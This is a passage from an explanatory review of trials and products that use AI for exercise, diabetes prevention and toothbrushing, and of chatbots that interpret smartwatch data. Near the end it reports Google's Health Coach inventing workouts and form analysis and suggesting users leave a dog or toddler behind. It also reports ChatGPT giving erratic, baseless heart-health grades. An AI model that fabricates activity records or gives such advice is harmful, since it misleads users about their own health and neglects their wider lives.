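The estimated gap of 692 fewer steps with the chatbot is also a projection back to the start, and it narrowed by 229 steps a week. Averaged over weeks one to four, the estimated gap is about 120 fewer steps with the chatbot (−692 + 2.5 × 229). This fits the summary by Stanford University (2026), where the researchers work, that activity increased by about the same amount in both groups. Neither the gap nor its weekly change was statistically significant.

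A trial this small could have missed a large benefit. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. With 27 people in each group, d has to be about 0.77 for the trial to detect it reliably, close to the 0.78 that Jörke and colleagues calculate. If average daily steps have a standard deviation of about 2,000, as in PEARL, that is roughly 1,600 steps a day. The trial probably would not have detected a gain of 1,000 steps, which is more than games and money together achieved in BE ACTIVE. Detecting a gain of 210 steps would take about 3,100 people. The rule ignores the extra information in daily measurements, so the trial may have been somewhat more sensitive, but not enough to change the conclusion.

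Jörke and colleagues acknowledge this. They designed the study mainly to learn how people use such an app, and they interviewed every participant. The more interesting difference was in attitudes. On a five-point scale, participants' belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with the chatbot and 0.8 without it. Satisfaction with their activity rose by 1.4 points with the chatbot and 1.0 without it. In interviews, the chatbot group talked more about enjoying exercise, counting gardening as activity and forgiving themselves for missed workouts.

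The researchers chose not to test these survey results for significance because they had asked dozens of questions without firm predictions. Based on the published averages and spreads, the margin of error for the first difference runs from about zero to 0.9 points. A difference like that could easily occur by chance in a long questionnaire.

It is also unclear whether the shift in attitudes would lead people to exercise more. Jörke and colleagues argue that it might, since in theories of behavior change, attitudes often shift before habits do. Activity appeared to hold up slightly better in the chatbot group's estimates over the four weeks. But people who come to believe their activity is already good for them might see less reason to increase it. One participant complained that the AI "kind of was talking me out of doing the work" by offering to make the plan easier.

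People with the chatbot did not exercise detectably more than those without it, although they spent 5.6 times as long in the app, which a company might report as a success. When asked what kept them going, participants in both groups mostly named the plans, the notifications and the garden, not the conversation.

### AI-led and human-led diabetes prevention

People with prediabetes have blood sugar above the normal range but below the threshold for diabetes. US doctors can refer them to a year-long Diabetes Prevention Program, in which a coach teaches a group to eat better, exercise and lose weight. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an app could replace the coach. The researchers randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes either to an app called Sweetch, which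 came with a digital scale, or to a program that human coaches ran remotely.

According to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*, Sweetch collects data such as steps, weight, location and calendar entries, infers what is getting in the user's way, and sends a notification tailored to that obstacle. For example, a full calendar suggests that the user lacks opportunity. A learning algorithm then checks whether the user acted on the message and adjusts later ones. Users can turn notifications off but can't change how often they arrive.

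To meet the composite main outcome, people had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5 percent, the threshold for diabetes, and meet at least one of three targets after 12 months. The researchers took the targets from the standards that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to approve prevention programs. The results for the separate targets come from a 2026 review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

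| Result after 12 months | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Met the composite outcome | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of body weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and did 150 active minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points (among those who started in the prediabetes range) | 26.9% | 26.9% |

This was a noninferiority trial, designed to show that a new treatment isn't worse than the existing one by more than a preset margin, in this case 15 percentage points. The app's success rate was 0.2 points lower than the coaches', and the margin of error extended to 8.2 points lower, so the app met the noninferiority standard.

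Fifteen points is a generous margin. The protocol's sample-size calculation assumed that half of each group would succeed, so a 15-point loss would be under a third of the benefit. Only 32 percent of the coached group succeeded, so an app with a true success rate of 17 percent, about half the coaches' rate, would still have been within the margin. The actual result was much better, but it leaves open the possibility that the app helps about a quarter fewer people than coaches do.

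### Why equal results do not prove less diabetes

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) says that the app "reduced the risk of diabetes similarly" to human-led programs. The trial did not show this directly, so the claim depends on older research, in which the original human-led program lowered the risk of diabetes by 58 percent, and on the assumption that people who meet the CDC's targets today get a similar benefit.

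The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either program helped. If 25 percent of people would have met the composite outcome without any program, the app and the coaches would each have helped only about 7 in every 100. The coached program may also have been weaker than the original. Only half of the people referred to it finished, and most local programs had moved to video calls during the pandemic. The move to video is less of a concern because the protocol cites evidence that remote programs produced at least as much weight loss as in-person meetings.

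The HbA1c target is the easiest to reach by luck. Suppose a fingerstick test is typically off by 0.15 points in either direction. About 17 percent of people whose blood sugar hadn't changed would then show a fall of 0.2 or more between two tests. HbA1c can also fall without either program. In an older trial described in *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, it fell by an average of 0.18 points over six months with usual care alone, and by 0.26 with an automated program. Random test error affects both groups equally, so it wouldn't favor the app over the coaches. But it adds successes that neither program caused, which can make the two programs look more alike than they are.

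Weight loss is a sturdier measure. There the coaches did slightly better, by 3.1 percentage points, but the difference was well within chance.

The protocol lists new cases of diabetes, identified from HbA1c alone, as a secondary outcome, but a trial with 368 people can provide little evidence about them. If 5 percent of a coached group developed diabetes in a year, a trial would need about 2,900 people to rule out more than two extra cases per 100 app users.

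The app's clearest advantage was that more people started the program. In the app group, 93 percent began and 64 percent completed it, compared with 83 percent and 50 percent of those referred to coaches. The completion rates are hard to compare because the protocol defines completion as at least eight weeks of engagement for the app and at least eight sessions for the coached program, in both cases spread over at least nine months. The higher rates did not lead to better results. Easy access might matter more outside a trial, because the researchers paid for the coached programs and paused enrollment when no new group was due to start within 30 days, which removed two obstacles that ordinary patients face.

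### Which part of the app helped

A follow-up analysis, *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026), looked only at people in the app group. Those who opened the app on more than 175 days had 2.6 times the odds of meeting the composite outcome, compared with those who opened it on fewer than 50. Lalani and colleagues warn against reading this association as cause and effect, and they list other explanations. Frequent users were older and started at a lower weight, and they may have been more motivated. People who are losing weight may also open the app more often because they like seeing their weight fall.

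The analysis also raises doubts about how much the AI contributed. Of the 128 people who answered a survey, half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, while 29 percent said the same of the notifications, which the learning algorithm controlled. People can misjudge what influences them, and a notification may work without anyone remembering it. Still, the result would be much the same if a bathroom scale and a weight log accounted for most of the effect. A trial could test this by giving everyone the scale and the tracking tools but sending the adaptive notifications to only half.

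The 2026 review describes a study that came close to making that comparison. Chadwick and colleagues compared AI-personalized messages with static ones, though assignment was not fully random. They found no difference in body mass index or in the odds of being active for 30 minutes a day. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a trial with more favorable results, which assigned 225 adults with prediabetes to a Mediterranean diet or to a diet that an algorithm tailored to their blood sugar responses. HbA1c fell by 0.16 points with the tailored diet and by 0.08 with the Mediterranean one. The tailored group also used an app linked to a continuous glucose monitor, so it is unknown how much of that small difference came from the algorithm.

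EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports on another follow-up to the trial and concludes that patients still value human relationships when they try to change their habits. An app that produces the same weight loss as a class but satisfies patients less may still be a good option, mainly for people who can't attend one.

### Small trials and large effects

Earlier trials of AI for exercise were much smaller than PEARL. *The role of Artificial Intelligence in interventions to reduce physical inactivity* (Harrison, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 randomized trials with 3,282 participants in total, fewer than half as many as PEARL analyzed. It found some evidence that AI assistance increases step counts, but no strong evidence that it makes people more active. None of the trials used a large language model, and the reviewers rated 12 of them as having a high risk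 of bias.

*Supplementary Information C*, a set of summaries of such trials, gives the figures for the first four rows below.

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Extra steps a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyCoach, a voice assistant for cancer survivors | 45 | A booklet | 3,569 |
| CalFit, adaptive step goals | 64 | A fixed goal of 10,000 | 960 |
| CALO mama Plus, general health advice | 141 | No app | 922 (not significant) |
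| DIAMANTE, adaptive messages | 195 | No daily messages | 470 |
| PEARL, adaptive messages (second month) | 7,711 | No messages | 210 |

The estimated gain falls steadily as the trials get larger. One likely reason is that a small trial can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, and significant results are easier to publish. The programs and participants also differed, so size may not explain the whole pattern. One small trial, with 122 people, found that a chatbot added only 9 steps a day.

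DIAMANTE provides the best evidence that an algorithm can help by learning which messages to send. The trial ran for 24 weeks between 2020 and 2022 among people with both diabetes and depression, who averaged about 2,300 to 3,700 steps a day at the start. Daily steps rose by 606 when an algorithm chose the messages, by 59 when they were chosen at random, and by 136 without daily messages. The advantage over random messages was highly significant, unlike PEARL's. Very inactive people may have more room to improve, and the algorithm had almost three times as long to learn as PEARL's. A trial as large as PEARL in a similar population would show how much of the gain was real.

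### My Heart Counts

Stanford is running a larger test of language-model coaching on My Heart Counts, a research app that began in 2015 and enrolled more than 40,000 people in its first two weeks. In an earlier trial on the app, four kinds of automated coaching raised step counts in the short term, but MedTech Dive reports that few participants stayed and that use of the app dropped sharply.

Schmiedmayer, Johnson and colleagues describe the new trial in *Design and Rationale of the My Heart Counts Cardiovascular Health Study*. It began recruiting in March 2026. Each participant gets one week of daily messages from a language model and one week of generic reminders to take 7,000 steps, in random order. The researchers trained the model on a psychological theory that divides people into stages, from not considering exercise to keeping up a habit, and it writes a different kind of message for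 each stage. The main outcome is average daily steps in each week. The trial appears not to have reported results yet.

*Your Heart in Your Pocket* (Handler, 2026) reports that in the team's earlier work, people strongly preferred the model's messages to those of human experts. The new trial measures whether the messages get people to exercise, since liking a message may not be enough.

Because every participant tries both kinds of message, differences between people largely cancel out, and the trial can detect smaller effects than an ordinary trial of the same size. The planned 1,000 participants are supposed to give it a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 500 steps a day. But under the researchers' own assumptions about how much step counts vary, about 230 people with complete data would be enough. If 800 people complete the trial, it could detect a difference of about 270 steps,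 which is larger than the gain PEARL's algorithm produced over no messages in that trial's second month.

This design also prevents motivation from distorting the comparison between the two weeks. Handler's suggestion that it solves the problem of apps attracting people who are already motivated is only partly right, because everyone in the trial still chose to download a heart-health app. Schmiedmayer and colleagues name this kind of selection as a major limitation. The one-week periods are also a limitation. The effects of a good first week could carry over into the second and make the two kinds of message look more alike, and a week is too short to show whether people keep walking after the novelty wears off.

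## Oralytics: a brushing reward with a cap and a penalty for too many messages

Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, can decide not to send a message, whereas PEARL's algorithm had to send one every day. Its reward also includes a penalty for sending too many messages. Users get an electric toothbrush with sensors that record how long they brush and how hard they press. An hour before the user's usual morning and evening brushing times, a contextual bandit decides whether to send a message. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), the software then picks the message's content at random. The message may tell users they have won a gift for themselves or for their favorite charity, or it may contain a question and answer (in the morning) or feedback on recent brushing (in the evening).

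### The reward

Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2023), define the quality of a brushing session as

Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds a person brushes and P is the number of seconds they press too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds. Someone who brushes for 120 seconds and presses too hard for 10 of them scores 110. Someone who brushes for four minutes and presses too hard for 20 seconds scores 180 instead of 220, so the algorithm gains nothing by encouraging such long sessions. The cap is generous, since it still rewards a third minute and doesn't penalize a fourth. The formula also has an odd feature at the other end, because a person who presses too hard the whole time scores zero, the same as one who doesn't brush.

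The algorithm maximizes R = Q − C, where C is a cost that applies only when it sends a message:

C = ξ₁ (if B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5) + ξ₂ (if Ā > 0.8)

B̄ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of the past week's 14 decisions in which the algorithm sent a message. Both are weighted averages in which the latest event counts about 2.6 times as much as the one a week earlier. The weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ set the size of the penalty in seconds of brushing.

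The 111-second threshold is the median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people, with sessions over two minutes counted as two minutes. Someone who brushes well for two minutes each time can miss about one session a week and still average more than 111 seconds. Experts on the team chose the other two thresholds, which correspond to sending messages at roughly 50 and 80 percent of recent decisions. Good brushers have the lower limit because the team expected messages to annoy them more.

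Under these limits, after a week without messages, a good brusher can receive six in a row before the next one carries a penalty, and anyone else can receive ten. One message every morning never triggers the penalty, because Ā is about 0.48 each time the algorithm sends one.

### Why a simple bandit needs the penalty

A simple bandit doesn't account for later annoyance, and Trella and colleagues assume that a message can't make the next brushing session worse. Under that assumption, withholding a message never increases the bandit's expected reward unless there is a penalty for sending one. Without a penalty, the bandit could send all 140 possible messages in a 70-day trial, even if users were ignoring them by the second week.

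A more complex algorithm could learn how today's message affects next week's brushing, but it would need more data than about 72 people with erratic brushing habits can provide. Oralytics instead uses a penalty that subtracts a rough estimate of the later harm from today's reward. The designers choose the size of that estimate in advance.

The team tested different weights on simulated users modeled on 13 real people. The version with no penalty did worst in every setting, both for the average user and for those who brushed least. But the simulation was bound to favor a penalty somewhat, because simulated users became less responsive at the same thresholds that trigger the penalty. The 13 people had never received messages, so their data couldn't show how quickly real users tire of messages.

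### When sending stops paying

A message is worth sending if the extra brushing it is likely to produce exceeds C. The table uses ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 100, the values the researchers planned before the trial but intended to reconsider, so the weights are illustrative. The two users are also illustrative. The frequent brusher usually scores 115 seconds, and a message adds 5. The rare brusher skips most sessions and averages 30 seconds, and a message adds 20.

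| User | Recent messages (Ā) | Reward without a message | Reward with a message | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent brusher | 0.3 | 115 | 120 | Send |
| Frequent brusher | 0.6 | 115 | 120 − 100 = 20 | Stay silent |
| Frequent brusher | 0.9 | 115 | 120 − 200 = −80 | Stay silent |
| Rare brusher | 0.3 | 30 | 50 | Send |
| Rare brusher | 0.6 | 30 | 50 | Send |
| Rare brusher | 0.9 | 30 | 50 − 100 = −50 | Stay silent |

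A penalty of 100 almost rules out a message, because the message would have to add more than 100 seconds of brushing to be worth sending. With weights of 10, the choices in the frequent brusher's rows would stay the same, but the rare brusher should get a message even at 0.9, because 20 extra seconds outweigh a penalty of 10. The choice of weights therefore matters most for people who respond well to messages.

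In practice the algorithm doesn't switch this sharply. It predicts rewards with a linear formula in which recent brushing and recent messages are separate terms, so it can't reproduce a sudden jump at 0.5 or a rule that applies only to good brushers. It can learn that messages become gradually less worthwhile as they accumulate. It also keeps the probability of sending a message above 0 and below 1, so it sometimes sends one when it predicts that not sending would be better.

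### HeartSteps and ADAPT

HeartSteps, an app that suggests short bouts of activity, uses data instead of fixed weights to estimate a message's later negative effects. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the version built for a 90-day trial in people with slightly raised blood pressure. The app decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion, and its reward depends on the steps a person takes in the next 30 minutes. In an earlier 42-day study of 37 adults, suggestions had less effect the longer people were in the study, which gave the team reason to worry about sending too many.

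The app keeps a running total of recent suggestions, called the dosage. At each decision it multiplies the total by 0.95, and adds 1 if the user has received a suggestion since the last decision. A suggestion's contribution halves in a little under three days. Every night the algorithm estimates how much another suggestion would reduce later rewards at each dosage. The next day, the chance of sending one is the probability that its immediate benefit exceeds that reduction, kept between 10 and 80 percent.

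In simulations, this algorithm earned more total reward than an ordinary bandit for 29 of 37 users. It also modeled steps differently, so the adjustment for dosage may not explain all of the gain. Early data from eight real users showed that the algorithm could be slow to react. One person who had responded well began to respond less around July 10, but the probability of sending a message didn't start to fall until about July 16. Oralytics' fixed penalty takes effect after a predictable number of messages, whether or not the user has tired of them.

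Steps in the next half hour may be the wrong reward for people who need to stay active for years. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents the algorithm for ADAPT, a nine-month trial with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients that was due to begin in fall 2026. About half the patients will get suggestions from the algorithm. The algorithm's reward is a weekly questionnaire score for how people feel about being active, since people who like exercise tend to do more of it later.

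ADAPT's algorithm allows for two effects of a suggestion. It may lead to a pleasant walk, which could improve that week's score. But frequent suggestions may make the app seem less useful, so that people open it less and stop wearing the tracker, which lowers their scores in later weeks. These effects are hard to separate because there is only one score for each week's 12 decisions.

Liu and colleagues tested five versions on simulated patients modeled on 28 people from an earlier trial. Only one did better than sending suggestions at random half the time; random choice was also hard to beat in PEARL. The better version also estimated how much each of the 12 decisions had contributed to the weekly score, and its advantage was small unless the simulated suggestions had a strong effect.

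### What the Oralytics trial found

The first Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 72 of them, because a software fault spoiled the other seven patients' data. Every participant received the app, as *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes, so the trial can't show how much the app as a whole improved brushing. But because chance partly determined who got a message and when, the data can be used to estimate a message's short-term effect. The 2025 paper leaves that analysis to later work and examines only whether the algorithm learned.

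For each of 16 situations, the researchers reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where messages gave no advantage in that situation, to see whether the algorithm's apparent learning in the real trial could be luck. In at least two situations, it was probably not luck. The algorithm learned to send evening messages to people who had been brushing poorly (about 28 seconds on average), had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that morning messages did not help people who brushed for about 100 seconds, had received messages at 45 percent of recent decisions and had opened the app. A third pattern that looked like learning when graphed was probably due to chance.

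The finding about good brushers calls for some caution, because some of what the algorithm learned about when not to send a message may reflect the designers' expectations more than users' behavior. The algorithm learns from R, which already includes the penalty, and because its formula is linear, the penalty can also affect what it learns about situations just below the thresholds.

The algorithm also learned one set of rules from everyone's data instead of separate rules for each person. In simulations based on the trial, this shared version averaged 69.7 seconds of brushing quality, compared with 69.4 for a version that learned from each person alone. The 0.3-second gain is very small, and both averages are far below the recommended two minutes. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports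 that staff checked whether the algorithm was sending an unreasonable number of messages and never found that it was. The algorithm crashed twice, and both times users' phones followed a backup schedule.

A randomized trial with 230 adults should show whether the app improves brushing. A copy of its registration, Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, lists a January 2026 start and an expected completion in September 2027. As of December 2025, the trial was enrolling patients by invitation at community dental clinics in California. Everyone uses the electric toothbrush for 19 weeks, but only half get the coaching. If the coached group brushes better, researchers won't be able to tell whether the learning algorithm contributed, because no group receives messages at random. The trial measures how often and how long people brush, not whether their teeth decay.

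### Two trials that examined teeth

Brushing with fluoride toothpaste prevents decay, so brushing is a better-supported proxy than HDL cholesterol was. But messages might not change brushing enough to matter. Borrelli, Endrighi and colleagues (2025), in *Parent-Targeted Oral Health Text Messaging for Underserved Children Attending Pediatric Clinics*, randomly assigned 754 parents of young children in Boston to receive texts about oral health or about other topics, such as reading and child safety. The texts ran for four months, with a one-month booster later.

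After two years, 65.1 percent of parents in the oral health group said their child's teeth were brushed twice every day, compared with 54.4 percent in the other group. The difference is about 11 percentage points, or roughly one extra brushing a week. After adjustment for the children's ages and earlier brushing, the odds ratio was 1.77, which can be misread as a 77 percent improvement. New decay in baby teeth was about equally common in the two groups, affecting an estimated 43.0 percent of children in the oral health group and 42.7 percent in the other.

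Those last two figures are uncertain because the pandemic kept many families away. Only 42 percent of the children had the final dental examination, so the researchers estimated the missing results statistically. Among the children examined, new decay was slightly more common with the oral health texts (43.1 percent, compared with 39.1), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The margin of error includes both a fall in decay of about a quarter and a similar rise.

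The BRIGHT trial in the UK was larger and tested older children. It enrolled 4,680 pupils aged 11 to 13 at 42 secondary schools (Marshman, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2024, *Behaviour change intervention (education and text) to prevent dental caries*). In each school, one randomly chosen year group had a lesson on brushing and then received two texts a day. The texts continued until the trial ended or the pupil asked to stop receiving them, according to *Process Evaluation of a Secondary School‐Based Digital Behaviour Change Intervention*.

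These pupils were more likely to report brushing twice a day after six months, but dental examiners found no difference in decay or plaque after two and a half years among the 2,383 pupils they could follow up. The title of the University of Leeds' article, *Text messages 'help improve teen tooth health'*, therefore overstates the result, although the article does report the lack of effect on decay. There were signs of less decay among pupils eligible for free school meals, but a result in one subgroup of a trial with no overall effect could easily be chance.

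### Why decay did not fall

Some of the reported improvement in brushing may not be real. Parents who had received months of texts about brushing, with badges for reaching goals, knew what a good answer was, as did pupils who had just had a lesson on the subject. Borrelli and colleagues asked parents to go through the previous week day by day, a method they describe as valid, but it still depends on parents' honesty and memory. The 230-person Oralytics trial is a better test of whether messages change brushing because it used a sensor toothbrush, which largely removes this problem.

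Borrelli and colleagues suggest that two years may be too short for better habits to prevent decay. That's hard to reconcile with their own results, because about 43 percent of the children developed new decay in that time, so there was plenty to prevent. BRIGHT's plaque results also count against this explanation. Plaque builds up within days when people brush badly, so pupils who were still brushing better at the end should have had less of it. Either the improvement had faded by then or it was never large.

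Diet may have limited the benefit of brushing. The Boston texts did not significantly change how many sugary drinks or how much decay-promoting food children consumed. Both groups had similar diets, so a difference in diet can't have hidden a large benefit, but a child who sips juice all day may gain less from an extra brushing.

The simplest explanation is that the change in brushing was too small to produce a detectable fall in decay. Suppose, for illustration, that brushing twice a day lowers a child's risk of new decay over two years by 15 percentage points. If texts get an extra 11 in every 100 children to brush twice a day, the share of children with new decay falls by about 1.6 points. A trial would need roughly 15,000 children in each group to detect that reliably. Borrelli and colleagues had planned for a fall of almost 10 points, about six times as large.

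## Chatbots that interpret smartwatch data

The Oralytics algorithm decides only whether to send a message, but a chatbot with access to someone's health data can respond to any question about it, even one the data can't answer. In January 2026, OpenAI began letting people on a waiting list connect their fitness trackers and medical records to ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tried it on ten years of Apple Watch data. The chatbot gave him a failing grade for heart health, which his doctor and a prominent cardiologist rejected.

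### The columnist's grades

The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the column, *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, describes the test. Fowler connected ChatGPT to Apple's Health app, which held 29 million steps and 6 million heart rate measurements, and asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity. ChatGPT gave him an F. When he questioned the grade, ChatGPT called it a blunt reading of device data and offered a more useful assessment if he added his medical records. After he added them, the grade rose to a D. He later repeated the question several times, and the grades ranged from F to B. Anthropic's chatbot Claude first gave him a C, and its later grades varied between C and B minus.

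Fowler's doctor said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who studies the use of AI in medicine, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless".

ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol when it gave the D. Large trials support lowering blood pressure and LDL cholesterol to prevent heart disease. Yet ChatGPT based much of its negative assessment on VO2 max, a measure of fitness that the watch can only estimate. It also emphasized heart rate variability, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgment.

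### Estimating VO2 max from the wrist

VO2 max is the maximum rate at which a person's body can use oxygen during exercise, measured in milliliters per kilogram of body weight per minute. People with a higher VO2 max tend to live longer. VO2 max also predicts cardiovascular events better than high blood pressure or high cholesterol does, according to *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026).

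To measure VO2 max, a laboratory has someone run on an increasingly steep treadmill, close to exhaustion, while a machine analyzes their breath. An Apple Watch estimates it by recording how the heart responds to ordinary outdoor walks, runs and hikes, then extrapolating to maximum effort using the wearer's age, sex, height and weight. Heat, rough ground, coffee or a heavy bag can raise the heart rate and make the wearer look less fit.

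Several small studies have compared watches with laboratory tests. In *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (2025), Lambe, O’Grady and colleagues tested people who mostly wore an Apple Watch Series 9. The same Dublin group later tested the Series 10, and also tested Google's Pixel Watch 3 in *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (2026). *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake* compared the older Series 7 with a test on an exercise bike.

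| Watch | People | Average error (mL/kg/min) | Average size of error, in either direction | Expected range for 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 7 | 19 | 4.5 too low | 15.8% | 19.8 too low to 10.8 too high |
| Apple Watch, mostly Series 9 | 28 | 6.1 too low | 13.3% | 18.3 too low to 6.1 too high |
| Apple Watch Series 10 | 35 | 6.3 too low | 13.2% | 18.2 too low to 5.7 too high |
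| Google Pixel Watch 3 | 26 | 0.5 too low | 8.7% | 12.6 too low to 11.5 too high |

Fowler writes that Apple's estimates can run low by an average of 13 percent. In the 2025 study, 13 percent was the average size of the error in either direction, and the estimates were about 12 percent too low on average. Apple's own validation found a much smaller average error of 1.2 to 1.4 points.

Apple's estimates run about 6 points low on average, so adding 6 points to each one would correct the average error. But the errors also vary from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so roughly a third of the corrected estimates would still be off by more than 6 points. The Pixel Watch has almost no average error, but its errors vary about as much as those of the two newer groups of Apple Watches.

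Errors of this size matter for predicting health. An increase of 3.5 points in VO2 max is associated with 11 percent lower mortality. If that ratio holds across the scale, an estimate 6.25 points too low makes someone's risk of dying look about 23 percent higher than it is, and an estimate 18 points too low makes it look more than 80 percent higher. When Lambe and colleagues sorted people into fitness bands, the Series 10 placed only 5 of 35 people in the right band and 18 at least two bands away. The Pixel Watch placed 8 of 26 in the right band.

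These figures may not apply to Fowler. Participants in the Series 10 study were 23 years old on average, and most were very fit. Among the ten less fit participants, the average shortfall was only 2.4 points. In the Series 7 study, the watch tended to overestimate VO2 max in unfit people, so it may falsely reassure those with the most reason to worry. Fowler doesn't report having a treadmill test, and without one nobody can tell how far off his estimate was.

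### From uncertain readings to one letter

ChatGPT also advised Fowler to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. When he asked for a chart of the decade, he saw big swings whenever he had bought a new watch. Suppose a man's resting heart rate stays at 60, but his first watch reads 2 beats too low and his second reads 3 too high. His chart jumps from 58 to 63 on the day he changes watches, and a trend line through the whole period slopes upward. Fowler's swings could have had other causes, but his heart is unlikely to have changed each time he bought a watch. Apple says it keeps improving these measurements, which makes new readings more accurate but harder to compare with old ones.

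ChatGPT then turned the uncertain readings into a letter grade, which doesn't show their margin of error. Suppose each grade covers 5 points of VO2 max and a woman's true value is in the middle of the C range. If her watch had errors like those of the Series 10, she would get an F 42 percent of the time, a D 31 percent, a C 19 percent and a B or an A 8 percent. Combining VO2 max with other measurements would help if their errors were unrelated, but the watch derives VO2 max, resting heart rate and heart rate variability from the same pulse sensor, so changing watches could shift all three at once.

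The grade changed when Fowler repeated the question with the same data, so the watch can't have caused the change. In some conversations ChatGPT lost track of his age, his gender and some recent vital signs, and it didn't always use his blood tests. Averaging ten answers would make the grade steadier, but it would still be wrong if the readings were misleading. Someone could also keep asking until they got a B. Topol warned that erratic grades could frighten healthy people and reassure unhealthy ones.

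Fowler asked for a letter grade, so the format was partly his choice. But the chatbots could have declined, as both did when asked to estimate the age at which he might die. He found ChatGPT more useful for narrower tasks, such as plotting his data or showing how his activity changed after he had children.

### The companies' replies and a better experience

OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working on more stable answers before opening the product to everyone. Anthropic said that chatbots' answers naturally vary, and that Claude can give only general context for health data, not a personal clinical analysis. Both companies said their health features were in early testing and couldn't replace a doctor. Apple said it had not worked directly with either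 company on these features.

That same week, Amy Gleason, an adviser to Medicare's parent agency, described a much better experience with ChatGPT Health. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* reports that Gleason's 27-year-old daughter, Morgan, has a rare autoimmune disease and took 21 medicines a day. She had been turned down for a trial of a new treatment because her records also listed ulcerative colitis. When she uploaded the records and asked for another trial, ChatGPT pointed her back to the same one, suggesting that she had a milder form of colitis that didn't disqualify her. It also found an old note on a tonsil biopsy that recommended checking for autoimmune disease, which Gleason said everyone had missed.

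The two accounts are compatible because the tasks were different. Morgan's doctors can open the file to check the biopsy note, and they can confirm or reject the suggestion about colitis. Fowler had no such way to check an F. ChatGPT also had written medical findings in Morgan's case, whereas much of its judgment of Fowler came from sensor estimates. Gleason herself said that patients should use these tools with a clinician.

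Even a wrong grade can lead to more medical care. Fowler's doctor ordered a new blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease. Fowler faults the chatbots because neither had suggested checking it. MedCity News asks whether a man at such low risk needed the test, or whether the doctor ordered it partly to reassure him.

Fowler's column is one person's test of an early version of ChatGPT Health, and Gleason's story is also a single case. Neither shows how often the tool misleads or helps people, and both may have drawn attention because they were extreme. To measure its reliability, researchers would need to collect many people's records, repeat the same question for each person, and have doctors grade the same records independently. A newer model might answer more consistently or refuse to give a grade, but it would still rely on the watch's estimate of VO2 max.

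### Google's Health Coach

In May 2026, Google replaced the Fitbit app with Google Health and launched Health Coach, a chatbot within the app that runs on its Gemini language models and requires a subscription costing $9.99 a month. Google says the coach first asks about the user's goals, routine, equipment and injuries. It combines the answers with data on exercise, sleep, food and the weather, and with medical records if the user shares them. It then draws up a weekly plan, suggests what to do each day and comments on the results. On its support site, Google describes the coach's guidance as informational and tells users not to rely on it for any medical purpose.

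Complaints began almost immediately. Android Authority relayed early reports of workouts that never happened. In August, TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* quoted a user who said they had received an analysis of their exercise form even though their Fitbit could not measure it. Others said the app had recorded folding laundry as swimming or invented runs at five in the morning. Google had not answered TechRadar's questions when the article appeared. In September, TechRadar described further complaints about wrong nutrition data.

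The language model may not have caused all of these errors. Trackers mistook household chores for exercise long before they had chatbots, so the laundry error may have come from the motion sensor. Missing data caused some of the other errors. TechRadar's fitness editor, Matt Evans, left his Fitbit off for a day, and the coach described the day as one of full recovery with little movement. Another user took the device off for a couple of hours, and the app recorded sleep although it had detected no heartbeat.

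Other advice put fitness ahead of the rest of the user's life. TechRadar's *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice* describes a Reddit user who walked their dog twice a day. When the coach asked why the walks were so slow, the user explained that the dog stopped to sniff. The coach later asked whether the user could leave the dog behind. Another user reported similar advice about a toddler.

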